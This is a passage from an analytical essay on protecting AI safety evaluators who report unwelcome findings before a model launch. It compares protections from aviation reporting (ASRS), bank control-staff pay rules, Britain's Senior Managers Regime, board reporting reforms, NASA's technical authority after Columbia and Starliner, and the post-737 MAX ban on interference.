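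Gitau and colleagues' proposal for criminal penalties is more doubtful still. Under it, a manager who knowingly and deliberately retaliated against someone for disclosing a substantial danger could face up to five years in prison. Few managers would be convicted, because intent is hard to prove, but many might give evaluators bland reviews to be safe. The company could then no longer use the reviews to learn who was good at the job.

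Anthropic supported SB 53, two industry groups opposed it, and three others opposed it unless it was amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They were responding to the whole bill, so their positions don't show what they thought of its protections for staff.

The laws and the accord leave the launch decision with the company, which is the most important part of management's case. They don't give an evaluator a veto, and none of them stops a chief executive from reading a red report in full and launching anyway, as long as the company follows its published framework. An evaluator has no claim against him for rejecting her advice, and may have one only if someone punishes her for giving it.

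## Protections tried in banking, aviation and spaceflight, and how they performed

The laws that cover AI evaluators are too new to have a record, but regulators and companies in other industries have tried for much longer to protect people who report bad news. Some of their methods only compensate people after a manager has punished them, while others change who pays them, who reads their reports, or what they gain by reporting.

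### Confidential reports with limited immunity

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew made a dangerous approach to an airport near Washington, and the airline shared the lesson only with its own staff. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 crashed while approaching the same airport, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA began a national reporting programme in 1975, but it also punished pilots who broke its rules, so they had good reason not to report their own violations. According to *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for pilots, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a neutral third party in April 1976, with FAA funding.

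Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to an organisation with authority to fix it. They return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, who can keep it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report.

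A pilot who broke a rule also gets some protection from the FAA. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She filed her report within ten days.

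The FAA also may not use a pilot's report against her, except for information about accidents and crimes, under a regulation that Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* reproduces. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report the mistake quickly.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. Some alerts lead to small, useful repairs. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots might miss in bad weather.

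These figures show that people use the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. They are also a poor measure of flight safety. Reports fell by 39 per cent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

An AI evaluator would gain less than a pilot does from a reporting system like NASA's. She has broken no rule, so immunity from a regulator would not help her, and the penalty she fears comes from her employer. Her name would also be easier to guess, because a pilot's report is one of about 100,000 a year. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and a delay of five working days would use up most of the time before the hypothetical launch.

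The system would suit her team lead better. If he realised a week after the launch that his summary should have mentioned the untested filter, he could admit it without penalty, provided he had left it out by accident. Other AI companies could then check their own filters, whereas TWA's pilots received no such warning about United's near miss.

### Separate pay for the people who check the business

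After the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, adopted principles for pay at banks. One, from 2009, covers staff in control functions, who check the business rather than run it. Under it, banks should pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee, and enough to reflect their importance.

European Union law requires banks to base control staff's pay on how well they meet the objectives of their own function. It also requires the board's remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. Britain has a similar rule on control staff's pay. It removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023 and shortened the wait for deferred bonuses in 2025, but neither change concerned that rule. American regulators have relied mainly on guidance.

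The rule is meant to keep a risk officer from earning more when a trading desk makes a profit, and to keep the head of that desk from cutting her bonus for objecting to a trade. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this can work. Auditors became much more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them, although other rules changed at the same time.

The rule's effect on banks is harder to judge. Many countries adopted it at about the same time as stricter capital requirements, so there is no obvious group of similar banks without it. It also did not prevent the failures at Credit Suisse, where the risk department failed to keep Archegos within its limits even though Swiss banks were already supposed to avoid conflicts of interest in the pay of control staff. Independent pay gives risk officers less reason to stay quiet, but it does not ensure that anyone follows their instructions.

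A bank can also follow the rule and leave much of the problem in place. The bonus of the Commonwealth Bank's chief risk officer depended partly on the whole bank's results, which is different from paying him for one division's sales. If a bank has ten equally profitable divisions and a risk officer's bonus is proportional to total profit, stopping a deal that would have added 20 per cent to one division's profit means she gives up a 2 per cent increase in her bonus. At an AI company that earns nearly everything from one model, she would give up almost 20 per cent for the same decision. A bonus for company results would therefore reward her for letting the model launch, and so, to some extent, would her shares.

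### Named executives and a whistleblowers' champion

In 2016 Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks. A bank must tell regulators which executive is responsible for each important area. If the bank breaks the rules in one of these areas, regulators can fine or ban the responsible executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. At the Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, auditors found that a weakness had persisted for two years because nobody was responsible for the process.

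Larger British banks must also appoint a non-executive director as whistleblowers' champion. This director oversees the bank's whistleblowing arrangements, including its protection of staff from retaliation, and makes sure the board receives a report on them at least once a year. The arrangements cover breaches of the bank's own policies as well as the law. An evaluator's report that her AI company was about to ignore its own safety framework would fit this rule more easily than it would fit California's SB 53.

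A case at Barclays tested the rule almost immediately. In June 2016 the bank's directors received anonymous letters about a recently hired senior employee. Jes Staley, the chief executive, thought the criticism was unfair and had the bank's security staff try to identify an author. They failed, and the board learned of the attempt early in 2017. In May 2018 regulators fined Staley £642,430 and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job.

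The fine shows that a chief executive can be penalised for trying to identify a critic, even if he fails. But the case could still discourage employees from writing similar letters. Barclays was already required to have a whistleblowers' champion when Staley began his search, and staff helped him. He was fined nearly two years later, while still chief executive.

Regulators have penalised few other senior managers under the regime. When the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said it was improving individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and executives who feel more responsible may keep better records of their decisions without listening more carefully to bad news. In July 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden. Its plans concentrated on reducing approvals,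 checks and paperwork and moving the rules for less senior staff out of legislation, rather than on abolishing the champion.

The champion can help only if a warning reaches him. The invented evaluator told her team lead about the red status in the ordinary way, so a champion would probably have heard nothing until she complained about her performance review. Personal responsibility would have changed more, because an executive who knew a regulator might later ask what he had done about the filter would have had a reason to ask about it before the launch. But he might also have preferred not to be told, so a regulator has to treat avoidable ignorance as a failure too.

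### Full reports to the board, with the responsible manager present

The inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank found that most members of the audit committee relied on summaries of the worst audit reports. The bank's reforms were meant to give the committee the full Red reports and have the manager responsible for each weakness explain it in person.

This leaves whoever writes the summary with little to gain from omitting a sentence that directors will read anyway. The responsible manager also has a reason to fix the problem before the next meeting, since otherwise he will have to explain why it is still there. In the invented launch, the board committee would have had the evaluator's own page, with both scores and the untested filter, and could have questioned the head of product about it.

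The Commonwealth Bank carried out its reforms under a formal undertaking to APRA, the banking regulator. By September 2021, a reviewer had assessed every recommendation as closed (Commonwealth Bank, 2021). APRA had already cut the bank's extra capital requirement from A$1 billion to A$500 million in November 2020 because of its progress. If investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, holding A$1 billion of extra capital costs them roughly A$100 million a year. The bank therefore had a large financial reason to finish the work, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sending directors full reports.

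Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) concluded in January that the bank had sustained the results of its reforms in all 15 areas examined. Promontory, a consulting business owned by IBM, met bank representatives over several weeks and sat in on several risk committee meetings. It found that leaders still supported the reforms, and staff consistently said problems were less likely to go unnoticed. It also warned that financial success can make people less attentive to risk, and that they can challenge decisions less firmly when things are going well.

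The conclusion is encouraging, but the bank commissioned the review, supplied the information for it and checked a draft for factual errors. Promontory, the reviewer, had itself declared the reforms complete in 2021, so it was partly judging whether its own verdict still held. Its published summary does not mention Red reports or whether managers still answer for them in person. Better evidence for this reform would be how many Red findings recur, how long managers take to fix them, and how often directors ask for more work.

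Managers can still soften a full report by bargaining over the draft before directors see it. Auditors commonly show a draft to the managers they have audited, partly to correct mistakes, and an evaluator would probably do the same. Her manager may press harder for "moderately elevated" at that stage because directors will see every word. To guard against this, the company would have to keep her first rating and show directors any later change. Sending directors the full report also makes her more visible to the people whose work she has delayed, so reporting red could do more harm to her career unless something else protects her.

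### An engineering authority outside the launch programme

NASA briefly had a reliability and quality office in the early 1960s, funded by the human spaceflight programme. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or cost. The recommendation, published by Spaceflight Now, would have made this authority the only body that could waive a technical standard. The authority would also have decided what counted as an anomaly and independently checked whether a shuttle was ready to launch. Engineers with doubts would have answered to someone who gained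 nothing from an on-time launch, and programme managers would have needed that authority, which they did not fund, to approve any exception.

NASA adopted a looser version. Its engineering, safety and medical specialists hold "technical authority" and can escalate disagreements through a reporting line separate from the programme's. NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) for independent testing and review. The *2025 NESC Technical Update* describes the centre as still assessing high-risk projects, so it has lasted far longer than the office from the 1960s.

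The arrangement faced a hard test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first two astronauts to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not dock until four of them were working again. NASA and Boeing spent the summer debating whether the astronauts should come home in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Another thruster failed during the empty return, and one more failure in the same control axis would have killed a crew on board.

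Two reviews of those months give very different accounts of how NASA treated people who disagreed. The first is the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created to advise NASA on safety. The panel found that technical authority experts had "an appropriate voice", that NASA had demanded proof that a crewed return was safe, and that open retaliation for raising a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely".

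NASA released the other review, by an investigation team, in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes its findings, which drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Some interviewees felt they had to prove that the capsule was unsafe. Some thought strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's own programme lobbied for an optimistic reading of the data, which discouraged dissent. One person compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill".

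The reviews probably differ because the reviewers listened to different people. The panel watched formal meetings and spoke regularly with NASA's leaders, who were proud of having made a cautious decision. The investigators also interviewed engineers who had struggled to be heard. A company board could make the same mistake as the panel if it judged how freely evaluators speak by watching its own meetings.

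NASA reached the cautious decision, so the separate reporting line may have helped. The investigators also found that crew safety remained the main subject throughout. But the powers that the Columbia board wanted to give an independent authority were weak or unclear in this case. The panel could not tell how a requirement for backup in the crew module's thrusters had been waived, apparently without adequate data. NASA also accepted the risk of flying with thrusters that had failed on both earlier test flights, without solving the overheating problem. It did not classify the flight as its most serious type of mishap until 2026, citing the loss of control and the financial damage. The panel has since recommended that the agency declare such events promptly.

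Starliner's launch schedule put pressure on everyone, because the planned launch was less than six months away for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight. A team that always expects to launch within six months may never start a repair that takes a year, even if it ends up having five years. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, also reported a common belief among witnesses that managers in the programme could succeed in their careers only if Starliner launched. Aerospace America reported that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews sometimes overrode technical concerns, and a separate engineering line does not remove a goal that the whole agency shares.

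Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw many of the same difficulties in sharing bad news that he and two colleagues found when they studied the Columbia accident. This is only one scholar's comparison, but he knew the earlier case well.

NASA's response since then has been mixed. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reported in September that astronauts would not fly in Starliner again until 2028 because it needs more safety work, a long delay for a programme whose dates used to slip a little at a time. In May, however, the agency made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well. He also oversees the directors of NASA's research centres. NASA (2026) said the appointment would ensure autonomy in critical engineering decisions. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*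 (2026), the directorates that run missions now report to Isaacman instead of Kshatriya. This keeps some distance between Kshatriya and the launch programmes, but an engineer appealing to him would still be appealing to NASA's most senior civil servant, who has many other reasons to want missions to succeed.

The advisory panel had named four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting commitment from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). An AI company could announce that independence on an organisation chart within a week, but would need years to show that its leaders' commitment lasts.

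### A legal ban on interference

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. It forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can fine individual supervisors who do so. The employees must report interference to a designated office in the company, and may also report it directly to the FAA.

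The law targets managers who press delegates to sign. Even before the law, the FAA could penalise Boeing for pressuring delegates. In August 2020 it proposed fines of $1.25 million over events that began before the crashes and continued until February 2020. Some delegates had answered to managers who did not hold approved positions. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA found that the delegates had still done their work properly.

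The ban has not ended pressure on delegates. In 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of these, a delegate had found that a 737 MAX did not comply. A Boeing employee pressed the delegate to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The regulator learned of the delegate's judgement and acted on it, as it should. But investigators are less likely to discover cases in which the delegate gives in, because she then has her own reason to keep quiet.

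One case is too little evidence to tell whether the law has made interference less common. Boeing's surveys are not enough to tell either, because the company reorganised its delegates at about the same time. The penalty is also small. The FAA said it had used its full legal authority, but the fines for hundreds of violations totalled about a quarter of what Moody's once estimated Boeing made on a single MAX.

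The law's definition of interference covers blatant behaviour, such as harassment, berating or threats meant to influence a delegate's work, and other duties that conflict with that work. This leaves a large gap, because a manager who makes no threat but ranks a delegate slightly lower at the end of the year would be much harder to catch. Boeing's managers still had influence over delegates' pay when the FAA's expert panel reported in 2024.

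Before such a ban could protect AI evaluators, their findings would need a formal status, as a delegate's findings have. Otherwise, a manager can describe almost any pressure on an evaluator as an ordinary discussion of the evidence.

### How the protections compare

| Protection | Launch deadline | Pay tied to shipping | Career cost of blocking | Softened warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports with immunity | No effect | No effect | Hides the reporter's name if many people could have reported | An outside analyst reads her own words |
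| Separate pay for control staff | Removes the bonus for meeting the date | Helps if pay does not follow company profit | Managers she checks cannot cut her pay, but may still hurt her prospects | No direct effect |
| Named executives and a champion | An executive may have to justify rushing | Little effect | Makes retaliation riskier | Makes softening riskier for the executive |
| Full reports to the board | Directors can ask for a delay | No effect | May increase it by making her visible | Directly limits it, if nobody softens the draft |
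| Separate engineering authority | Should resist it; Starliner shows the limits | Puts her budget outside the programme | Gives her a different supervisor | Gives her a second route upwards |
| Ban on interference | Forbids open pressure to sign in time | No effect | Covers threats better than quiet penalties | Little effect |

These protections can make it safer for an evaluator to say that a study needs three weeks, but someone else still has to move the launch to give her that time. Different rules protect pay and limit the softening of reports, so a company that copied only one would leave a large gap. The invented evaluator would have needed separate pay to protect her next bonus, as well as a rule that sent her page to the directors.

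### Would independent staff raise too many alarms?

A risk officer who gains nothing from a launch but takes the blame for a disaster has good reason to object to everything. Managers complain that control functions do this, and Takáts's model of excessive reporting shows that the complaint can be justified. Caution can cause long delays, as it did with Starliner. Two astronauts on a test flight planned for about eight days stayed in space for more than eight months, and the next crew will not fly until 2028.

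The capsule landed safely without its crew, but an additional thruster failed, and the advisory panel concluded from that failure that the engineers had been right to worry. Neither the landing nor the failure is enough on its own to show whether they worried too much. If the chance of losing the crew had been one in 20, the capsule would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20, and few people would have accepted that risk with a second spacecraft available.

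An AI company would also struggle to judge a single red status by what happened afterwards. It could ask evaluators to attach a probability to each concern and compare these estimates with later findings. If an evaluator gives each of 20 suspected faults a 30 per cent chance of being real, follow-up tests should confirm about six. Confirming only two would suggest that she exaggerates, though chance could also produce so low a number. Most companies release too few major models to collect 20 cases quickly, so they would have to include smaller tests.

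The harm from false alarms also depends on whether a warning automatically stops anything. NASA's reporting system receives about 277 reports that lead to no alert for every one that does, which is manageable because no flight is delayed for them. A red status is a request for a senior person to decide, so an unwarranted one may lead to a meeting rather than a delayed launch. If an evaluator's red status blocked a launch automatically, over-warning could do more harm, and the company would have more reason to require a second opinion first.

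### Independence and access to information

People who are far from the work may be free to object but know too little to do so. With Starliner, NASA began by buying crew transport largely as a service. Investigators named Boeing's engineering and NASA's hands-off approach among the root causes of Starliner's problems, the latter because NASA did not gather enough data about the spacecraft. Independence from Boeing did not help NASA's engineers predict how the thrusters would behave, because they had too little information about them.

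Wells Fargo's chief risk officer had a similar weakness. Boeing's delegates, by contrast, knew the aircraft well, but their managers could influence their pay.

These examples support the objection to distancing evaluators from the product team, but not to paying them separately. An evaluator can sit with the team, attend its meetings and see its raw data while somebody outside the team sets her salary and writes her review. She may still be reluctant to disappoint colleagues she likes. A company could limit this by rotating evaluators between products, though it would lose some of their knowledge with each move.

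NASA's Engineering and Safety Center draws specialists from across the agency to examine projects. An AI company could similarly borrow engineers from another team to repeat an evaluator's most important tests. They would understand the technology and have less loyalty to the launch, but they would probably still own shares in the company. For its largest launches, the company would therefore need at least one reviewer who owns none.

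### Formal channels for show

A company may create a hotline, appoint a champion and hold training courses without wanting to hear concerns. NASA had formal routes for dissent and the Starliner team met often, but one official told investigators that "there wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", Roulette reported. People attended every meeting because there was no published agenda and the decision might be made at any of them.

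The number of reports alone doesn't show whether a reporting channel works. Few reports can mean that staff have no concerns or that they don't trust the channel, while many can mean that they trust it or that the company is badly run. Outcomes that hurt or embarrass management are harder to stage. NASA's decision to bring Starliner home without its crew embarrassed both the agency and Boeing, so dissent evidently had some effect, even though the process was unpleasant. Staley's fine was similar evidence that Britain's rules could be enforced against a chief executive, although the message was weaker because he kept his job.

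A reporting channel that exists only for show can be worse than none, because employees who trust it reveal themselves as critics. Before using a channel, it would help an employee to know who can see the names of people who report, whether any past report has delayed a launch, and where the people who made past reports work now.
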